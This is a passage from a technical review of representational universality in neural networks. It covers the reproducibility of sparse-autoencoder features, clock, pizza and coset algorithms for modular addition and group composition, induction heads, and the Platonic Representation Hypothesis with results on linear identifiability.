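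Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are more than noise because, as a group, they occupy roughly the same part of the activation space in every dictionary, even though the individual directions change. As in the example of size and tameness, two dictionaries can cover the same plane with different pairs of axes. In artificial data with known features confined to a few dimensions, autoencoders found the right subspace but not the right features. The evidence from GPT-2 needs careful interpretation because the unstable features span the equivalent of about 60 per cent of all dimensions, and any two regions that large overlap considerably. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary worked about equally well on another, which chance overlap would not explain.

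Some disagreement also comes from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of text and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared feature:

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
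|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of activations. By 25 million tokens, the dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but most of their features were different. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found a unique set of features.

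The figures may even overstate reproducibility. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both training runs started from the same random weights, and different starting weights would probably reduce the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but only if the training succeeds and a single set of features gives the best possible result. If several sets are equally good, the dictionaries may still disagree even with more data.

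Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a reason to expect a single best set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, called a dictionary, and that the inputs are varied enough to include all combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ features for some inputs. Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary should still recover the most common features, provided it allows the right number of active features per input. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones.

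The tests used two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, rarely matched across these collections, so similar data alone don't explain the shared features.

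This is compatible with the earlier findings if common features are stable and rare ones are not. A larger dictionary would then have a lower share of reproducible features but might have more of them in total. Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent for Pythia is about 13,800 features, and their 30 per cent for Llama is about 39,300, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ. But Peng and colleagues only compared dictionaries of the same network. Their results make it more plausible that a network has a definite set of common features, but do not show that another network has the same set.

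### What a failed match means

A score for how well the features of two networks match means little without a score for two dictionaries of the same network, obtained with the same kind of dictionary and the same matching rule. Suppose a researcher compares dictionaries of two networks and finds counterparts for 30 per cent of the features. If two dictionaries of the first network also agree on only 30 per cent, the networks may have exactly the same features, and the dictionary method may account for the whole shortfall. If those two dictionaries agree on 90 per cent, the networks do seem to differ.

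A successful match is more informative, since two features in separately trained dictionaries rarely respond to the same text by chance. But the match may reflect only the words in the text, as can happen with CKA between untrained language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions. Matches between more abstract features, such as one for negative judgements in several languages, are better evidence of shared learning.

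### One dictionary for several networks

One way to avoid the matching problem is to train a single dictionary on several networks at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of one to two billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models split text differently, so the researchers first cut it into short stretches that end at the same point for all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same 32,768 features, so feature 8,319, for example, is meant to be the same for every model.

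Two parts of the training favour features that the four models share. Half the time, the 128 features used for a stretch of text are selected using all four models' activations, and the rest of the time they are selected for all four using one model's activations. The feature strengths computed from one model's activations must also reconstruct the activations of the other three.

When each model later chose its features alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for dictionaries trained on one model each. Sharing therefore preserved 96.6 per cent of the performance. Ognev and colleagues also measured how closely a feature's strength in one model followed its strength in another:

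| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries of different models, matched afterwards | 0.43–0.45 |
| Separate dictionaries of one model, different seeds | 0.77 |
| Shared dictionary, each model choosing features alone | 0.785 |
| Shared dictionary, models choosing features together | 0.90 |

The first two rows compare dictionaries both within and between networks, which most studies do not do. Dictionaries trained separately on different models agree much less than those trained on the same model with different seeds, so instability in dictionary training explains only part of the mismatch between models. However, the within-model figure comes from a single pair of dictionaries for Qwen3, and differences in how the models split text may lower the cross-model figure.

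The last two rows are harder to interpret because the training rewards exactly what they measure. In an earlier version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each model's strengths reconstruct the other models' activations. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and of the 50 places in the text where a typical feature was strongest, the models agreed on 10, down from 20. Some of the sharing therefore comes from that requirement. Training still favored agreement without it, since the models had to use the same features for each stretch of text.

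Removing the requirement hardly changed how well each model's own activations were reconstructed. Evidently, many dictionaries fit a model about equally well, and joint training can produce one that also suits the other models. Randomly reassigning the features brought the correlation close to zero, which rules out chance as the explanation for the correlation but doesn't rule out the effect of joint training.

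A better test is to add a model that had no influence on the dictionary. The researchers trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the fourth model reached 98 per cent of the performance it had with its own dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different attention mechanism, reached 97 per cent when added to the four-model dictionary. In both cases the correlations with the original models were as high as before, but this is partly because the new encoder learned to choose the features that the original models had chosen. The quality of the reconstruction is stronger evidence, because a dictionary unsuited to the new model would reconstruct its activations poorly with only 128 features at a time.

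SharedSAE thus gives good evidence that one set of features can describe several networks nearly as efficiently as each network's own dictionary. Like the common activation space of Kim and colleagues, it is weaker evidence that researchers would find that same set by studying each network alone, and the low agreement between separate dictionaries counts against this. A joint dictionary may also miss features peculiar to one model, since a feature useful for all four reduces the total error more than a feature useful for one. About a fifth of the variance in each model's activations remained unexplained, and the models could differ more in that part.

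A feature that responds to the same text in every model can still affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each shared feature influenced each model's output, and these scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Amplifying a feature often pushed all four models towards the same topic, but features that detect a single token did not steer any of them.

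## Whether networks learn the same algorithm

Two networks could have the same features but combine them differently to reach an answer. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely on modular addition, a task simple enough for them to work out nearly everything a trained network does. Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2, because 14 is two past 12. The network receives two whole numbers below some modulus $n$, often a prime such as 59 or 113, and scores each of the $n$ possible answers. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6.

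### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed success is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the network did the addition.

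It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Because the network stores coordinates and not angles, it has to use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the corresponding one for the sine. For 8 and 6 this gives $(-0.5)(-1)-(-0.87)(0)=0.5$, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of roughly

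$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

where the frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ wrap around the circle. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one, some wrong answer would always score 99.8 per cent as high as the right one. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the right answer but rarely coincide elsewhere, so adding them makes the right answer stand out.

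The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Other groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a circle or the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock algorithm to every finite group. They trained networks to output the single operation equivalent to two given operations in succession.

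The method relies on the fact that matrices can stand in for the operations, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, a different sense of the word from a network's internal representation. The basic sets, which combine to give all the others, are called irreps, short for irreducible representations. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for operation $a$, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

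1. Look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The trace is highest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the irreps correspond to frequencies and the algorithm is the clock.

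Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, on seven groups with four random seeds each. They concluded that all of these networks used the same algorithm. But the number and choice of irreducible representations (irreps) varied from seed to seed, even among networks with the same design and training data. They call this "mixed evidence" for universality. It supports a weak form, in which networks share general principles, but counts against a strong form, in which they share specific features and circuits.

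### Clock or pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt even on the weak form. It compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention is fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which ordinary attention can do. Fixed attention can only average the two points, giving their midpoint.

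The midpoint is often enough to find the sum. For 8 and 6, it lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza because it uses points inside the circle, where midpoints with the same sum fall in the same pair of opposite slices.

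| Sum modulo 12 | Angle from the clock | Direction of the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.50 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 300° | none | 0 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |

The last two rows show the method's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, whatever their sum. In the pizza's score for a candidate answer, an extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions:

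$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, this formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock's formula. The network was 33 per cent accurate with one circle and 91 per cent accurate with three. The ordinary transformer needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

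Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers with a mixture of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks changed at a higher share. Some seemed to use both methods at once. However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

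### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. The exception was the simplest irrep, a single number that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

Instead, nearly every neuron responded to cosets. A coset is a set of operations with something in common, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that tests for this coset. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 5. Each input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place concerned, and the two contributions cancel if and only if the places are the same, leaving the neuron inactive. When the neuron is active,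 object 1 can't have ended up in place 5, so the network can rule out those 24 rearrangements. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can rule out every answer but one.

On this account, the irreps are a side effect, because any pattern that stays constant across each coset is built from only a few irreps. Stander and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a neuron would respond whenever the contributions failed to cancel, not only when their sum was positive. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the remaining error fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

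### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the three existing accounts of closely related tasks (clocks, pizzas and cosets) all describe versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, such as 12 = 3 × 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, one can first divide each number by 3. The remainders are 2 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2, which makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing by 4 instead gives remainders of 0 and 2, so the answer must again leave 2, which makes it 2, 6 or 10. Both lists are cosets, and the answer is 2 because it is the only number in both.

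A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, but a wave can do something similar. At frequency 20, moving three numbers along takes the wave through 60/59 of a turn, which is a full turn plus about 6 degrees. A neuron that follows this wave and peaks at 2 responds almost as strongly to 5, 8 and 11, as if it were testing for a remainder of 2 after division by 3. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of evenly spaced numbers an approximate coset. If the frequency $f$ and the modulus $n$ have no common factor, the spacing $d$ is the number for which $fd$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Here $d$ is 3, because $20\times3=60$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59.

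The proposed algorithm takes a handful of frequencies and, for each, uses neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer. Adding up the responses singles out the number that all these cosets share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, because each new frequency lowers the scores of a good share of the remaining wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, then with probability at least $\rho$ every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the right answer's score, provided that the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

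$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For a modulus of $n=59$, a probability of 90 per cent and a margin of one tenth, five frequencies are enough, and nine are enough if the modulus is a hundred times larger.

The tests covered MLPs and both of Zhong and colleagues' types of transformer, with one to four layers. Across a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. In the first layer, each neuron needed only a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. The number of frequencies increased logarithmically with the modulus, as predicted, whether or not the modulus was prime. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks of all types favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

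MLPs with a single hidden layer and no embedding (a learned vector for each number) were the one clear exception. They used about $n/2$ frequencies, which is every frequency available. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so sharply.

### Later evidence

Largely the same group re-examined the clock and the pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). If attention added the angles, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after it should form a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would fall on the same point. Averaging should produce a filled disc. The researchers examined one clock network and one pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues and found the same disc in both, with two dimensions explaining over 99 per cent of the variance within a frequency. They then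 trained 703 networks of each type and compared where the neurons responded most strongly. The results for fixed and ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is good evidence that the two types of transformer begin in the same way. They may still differ in other ways, because Zhong and colleagues had found that the distance between the two numbers affected the correct answer's score much more in the pizza network than in the clock network. A fourth type of network, an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, kept the two angles separate and so produced a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions instead of a disc. Adding the coordinates of the two circles turns this torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may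 mean that networks learn either one common shape or a flattened version of it.

Two networks can also seem to run different algorithms because the analysis suits only one of them. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a separate and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows, for a transformer trained modulo 113, that this came from analyzing the network with waves suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the transformer used only a few frequencies.

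He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the agreement mathematically in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, trained on the complete table of answers for any finite group. They prove that, with probability one, each neuron ends up with a single irrep (strictly, an irrep and its mirror image). In groups where order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, each neuron keeps the irrep that is strongest in it at the start, which is equally likely to be any of them. Training therefore guarantees the general form of the solution, but which neuron learns which frequency depends on the seed. The proof does not cover ReLU networks or training on only some of the pairs, the setting in which grokking occurs.

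### The same algorithm at which level?

Whether these networks all run one algorithm depends on how detailed a description one asks for:

| Description | Networks that fit it |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer to every sum | Every accurate network, including one that stores the whole table |
| Adds up waves that coincide only at the right answer | Nearly all those that McCracken and colleagues tested |
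| Adds the two numbers' points on a circle before the first layer of neurons | Both types of transformer, but not MLPs that receive the numbers side by side |
| Uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One particular network, since the frequencies vary with the seed |

McCracken and colleagues defend the second level by comparing it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph. Programmers recognise this as one algorithm even though two versions may store data differently and compile to quite different code. Their description also makes predictions that could have failed. The task does not require the number of frequencies to grow logarithmically, and the MLPs without embeddings show that it sometimes does not. The task also does not determine which waves a network uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly with any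 set of non-zero frequencies, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that hand-built networks can do so with square waves as well as cosines. Because so many solutions would work, the similarity among those that trained networks learn is informative.

However, the description may fit too easily. An approximate coset can be of any length, even the whole set of numbers, and a cosine wave is always positive on one unbroken stretch of its circle, so almost any neuron that follows a wave will count as responding to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors, but they loosened the idea after finding that networks often learned only one frequency that fitted it. The accounts of modular addition share little beyond the final step that Nanda and colleagues had already described in 2023,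 in which the network sums waves that peak together at the right answer. The comparison with remainders is illuminating but adds little to that description. The extension to all groups remains a conjecture.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested whether explanations of how networks work are precise enough to guarantee their accuracy. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and turned each explanation into a program that had to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A program can guarantee a higher accuracy when it uses more information about how the network works. All the networks they examined had both the irreps that Chughtai and colleagues had reported and the cosets that Stander and colleagues had reported. Yet the coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy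 of 0 per cent for every network, because it does not specify how strongly neurons respond or how their outputs combine.

Wu and colleagues' explanation fills in these details. In each group of neurons, the weights come from a fixed set of vectors that the irrep's matrices swap among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. Using this explanation, they could prove that 45 of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it gave no guarantee, and many of those turned out to depart from it in identifiable ways. The description that fitted every network was not detailed enough to give a guarantee for any of them. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves cautious assumptions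 that may be stricter than necessary.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not use cosets, and got qualitatively similar results. This is an example of the problem mentioned in the first section, that causal tests can support more than one algorithm for the same network.

The weak form of universality is still useful to someone trying to understand a new network. They would know what kinds of parts to look for, as a chemist does from the periodic table, but not which parts the network has or how they fit together.

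### Larger models

Groups are an unusually favourable case because mathematicians already knew every irrep and coset before anyone looked inside a network. Nobody has a comparable list of structures for language. The best-known candidate for a shared algorithm in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and now reaches "Mrs" again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, but their causal evidence was much stronger for small models than for large ones. Researchers usually identify these heads by their behaviour on repeated text, so finding them in two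 models is better evidence that the models share a strategy than that they share a mechanism.

Unlike transformers, the Mamba language model architecture has no attention heads. It carries information forward in a running summary of the text. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues found that Mamba continues repeated patterns with a circuit much like the one in transformers, except that Mamba's circuit stores information about each token one position later.

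## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the arguments for it

The findings so far don't establish why networks agree or where the agreement might lead. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed an answer to both questions. They hold that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" in how they represent their inputs, even when they differ in objective, training data and modality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Training data correspond to the shadows. A photograph of a street and a sentence describing it are two projections of the same scene, and a network trained on enough projections might recover something about the reality behind them.

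Huh and colleagues use "a statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events that generate the data. Roughly, the distribution describes which events happen, how often, and which happen together.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis combines four claims, each of which goes further than the one before:

1. Different networks represent the same inputs similarly.
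2. The similarity grows as networks get larger and learn from more varied data and tasks.
3. The growth has an endpoint, a single representation that all such networks approach.
4. The endpoint is a statistical model of reality.

Networks' representations could grow more similar and then level off while still far from identical. Huh and colleagues leave open whether their highest vision-language score, 0.16 out of a possible 1, reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. Networks could also converge on a representation that depends more on how people train them than on the world.

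*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) makes the last distinction precise. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the learned representation matches the hidden factors that generated the data. The third claim requires something like statistical identifiability, while the fourth requires structural identifiability, which takes extra assumptions about the data.

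The fourth claim also has practical consequences that would not follow from agreement alone. If images and text both lead to the same model of reality, images should help train a language model, and sentences should help train a vision model. Larger models should also make fewer false statements if their training data are varied and complete enough.

### Three arguments for convergence

Training searches a set of possible networks $\mathcal F$ for one with a low average error $\mathcal L$ on the data, often with an added penalty $\mathcal R$ for complexity:

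$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\mathcal L(f,x)\big]+\mathcal R(f)$$

Huh and colleagues derive one argument from each part of this formula: the tasks that define the error, the size of the set, and the preference for simple solutions.

The task argument has four premises:

1. Every task, and every training example, rules out some representations.
2. Fewer representations are therefore adequate for many tasks than for a few.
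3. Larger models learn from more data and more tasks. Predicting the next word of any text, for example, involves grammar, facts and arithmetic.
4. With enough data, a network that does well on its training examples also does well on new ones, so it must have captured real regularities.

General-purpose networks therefore have fewer and fewer adequate representations available to them, but those that remain need not be similar. The rim is only a tiny part of a disc, yet two points on it can be as far apart as any two points in the disc. The argument also holds only if networks share their tasks, or at least have tasks that a single representation can serve. Otherwise, each network's set of adequate representations could shrink towards a different one.

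The capacity argument assumes that a best representation exists for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks learn different approximations. A larger network is more likely to be able to express it, and better training methods are more likely to find it. If different objectives have similar optima, then large networks of different designs will learn similar representations. The weak point is the assumption of a single optimum. If many representations are equally good, a larger network can reach more of them, and size could just as well increase variety.

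Some small experiments still favour the argument. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images. As they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 neurons, the final representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other. More training data had the same effect. They always compared vectors with 64 entries, so a chance level that rises with width can't explain the trend. Nielsen and colleagues found the same effect of width, from 16 to 256 neurons, in networks that sorted points on a plane into classes. But agreement was almost unrelated to size among the 162 much larger image networks that Mahner and colleagues compared.

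The simplicity argument is meant to explain why networks would converge even though a network with a billion weights could fit its training data in a vast number of ways. Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, sometimes because engineers add a penalty such as weight decay, but also without any explicit penalty. They add that this bias gets stronger as networks grow. Without that premise, the argument could explain why networks agree but not why larger networks agree more.

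"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" connects simplicity to reality through the idea that the laws of nature are simple. This is a large step, because what is simple for a network depends on its design and training method. Networks trained to return their input unchanged, described earlier, consistently settle on a roundabout solution. A shared preference of this kind would make networks similar without making their representations more accurate.

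### What the task leaves open

The task argument has an exact version, and it gives both more and less than Huh and colleagues need. Roeder and his co-authors considered networks that choose among possible answers $y$, such as class labels or next tokens, with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's last representation of the input and $g(y)$ is the learned vector for answer $y$. Most classifiers and language models and many self-supervised networks have this form.

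Suppose two such networks, each with $M$ neurons in the last layer, always give the same probabilities. For any two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, the ratio of their probabilities must also be the same in both. The sums below the line cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\big(g_1(y_A)-g_1(y_B)\big)\cdot f_1(x)=\big(g_2(y_A)-g_2(y_B)\big)\cdot f_2(x)$$

Every pair of answers gives one such equation. If we take $M$ pairs and put the difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L_1$ and $L_2$, we get $L_1^\top f_1(x)=L_2^\top f_2(x)$. When both matrices are invertible, it follows that

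$$f_1(x)=A\,f_2(x),\qquad A=(L_1^\top)^{-1}L_2^\top$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input. The proof needs at least $M+1$ possible answers whose vectors point in enough different directions. GPT-2 easily meets this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons in its last layer. Researchers call the result linear identifiability.

This is much stronger than "fewer representations are adequate". Identical predictions leave exactly one representation, apart from an invertible linear map. But the map can be any invertible one, and such maps can change which inputs are neighbours. The cat and car from the first section, with the dog added later, show how:

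| Version | Cat | Dog | Car | Output weights | Cat score (cat, dog, car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 3, 5, 0 |
| Transformed | (3, 0.1) | (4, 0.2) | (3, −0.1) | (0.5, 15) | 3, 5, 0 |

The first new coordinate is the sum of the two old ones, and the second is a tenth of their difference. Both networks give the same scores, but the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in the original network and the car in the transformed one, where the car is 0.2 away and the dog is about 1 away.

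Adding more tasks doesn't help if they use the same layer, because the output weights for each new answer can undo the same map. So a common task can determine what a linear output layer can compute from a representation, but not the representation's kernel. Since Huh and colleagues define convergence in terms of kernels, the task argument alone can't establish it. The theorem also doesn't apply between a vision model and a language model, because they don't share the same set of possible answers.

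Measurements on language models fit this picture. Roeder and his co-authors compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were closer to being linear transformations of each other than three earlier layers were. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten language models with several architectures and 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi measured how far apart its predictions were for different texts, and how far apart its activations were for the same texts. The ranking of the distances between predictions was similar across models, with a mean correlation of 0.88. For activations, the mean correlation was 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. The models therefore agree more on their predictions, which the task fixes, than on the distances between activations, which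 it leaves open. Still, 0.61 is far above zero, so something is also limiting the choice of linear map.

### Nearly identical predictions

Real networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' probabilities does not guarantee similar representations (see the first section). In one of their pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers, the networks had nearly the same test error, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. These networks had only two neurons in the last layer, so training could get stuck in such arrangements more easily than it would with a wide layer.

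*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) later showed that closeness does carry a guarantee when it is measured in logits, the scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. If two networks' logits are close on average, their last representations must be close to linear transformations of each other.

Ordinary training controls the logits only weakly. If no answer ever has a probability below $\tau$, then

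$$(\text{logit distance})^2\ \le\ \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{KL divergence}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability can't be above 1 in 50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a tiny divergence therefore allows a large difference in logits. Unlikely answers cause this problem. Changing the probability of "spaceship" after "my pet is a" from one in a million to one in a billion hardly affects a model's training error, but it does affect the geometry.

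Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training small "student" networks to imitate a teacher network. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept much more of its linear structure than students that matched its probabilities. On one set of images, a linear classifier could easily recover certain attributes from the teacher's representations but could barely recover them from those of a student trained to match probabilities.

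All of this concerns the last layer. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove a result that would bring distances back. Suppose the part of the network after the chosen layer changes local distances by a factor of at most $1+L$ in either direction, and all runs end with the same outputs. Their representations at that layer then match up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

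$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the network. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is 0 and so is the error. The bound loosens quickly, though. The square root is already 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01 and 0.46 when it is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test in practice, although several common training techniques push networks towards it.

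### How training chooses the geometry

Shi and colleagues use a linear autoencoder, a network simple enough to solve mathematically, to show how training can determine properties of a representation that the task does not. The autoencoder multiplies its input by a matrix $E$ to get a short representation, then multiplies that representation by a matrix $W$ to reconstruct the input. As with any two consecutive linear layers, an invertible linear change to $E$ can be undone by changing $W$, so different representations can give the same reconstruction.

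The smallest case has one number in each matrix. A perfect reconstruction needs $we=1$. Both $e=1$, $w=1$ and $e=10$, $w=0.1$ satisfy this. If training takes very small steps, $e^2-w^2$ never changes. A run that starts with $e^2-w^2=0$ and reaches a perfect reconstruction with positive weights ends at $e^2=1$, and one that starts with $e^2-w^2=1$ ends at $e^2\approx1.62$. The random starting point therefore determines which solution training reaches, however much data the network sees.

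With several neurons, the conserved quantity is the matrix $C=EE^\top-W^\top W$. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda$ at the start of training fixes how much the final representation stretches squared lengths along some direction, relative to a balanced solution:

$$\text{stretch}=\frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}$$

Eigenvalues of 1 and −1 give stretches of 1.62 and 0.62. Because the stretch is uneven and differs between runs, two independent runs almost surely have a CKA below 1. More data does not remove the difference.

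With weight decay, all the best solutions on a given sample have the same distances between inputs. In the one-number case, weight decay penalises $e^2+w^2$, which is smallest when $e$ and $w$ are equal, so every run ends up with the same $e^2$. Forcing $W$ to be the transpose of $E$ has the same effect.

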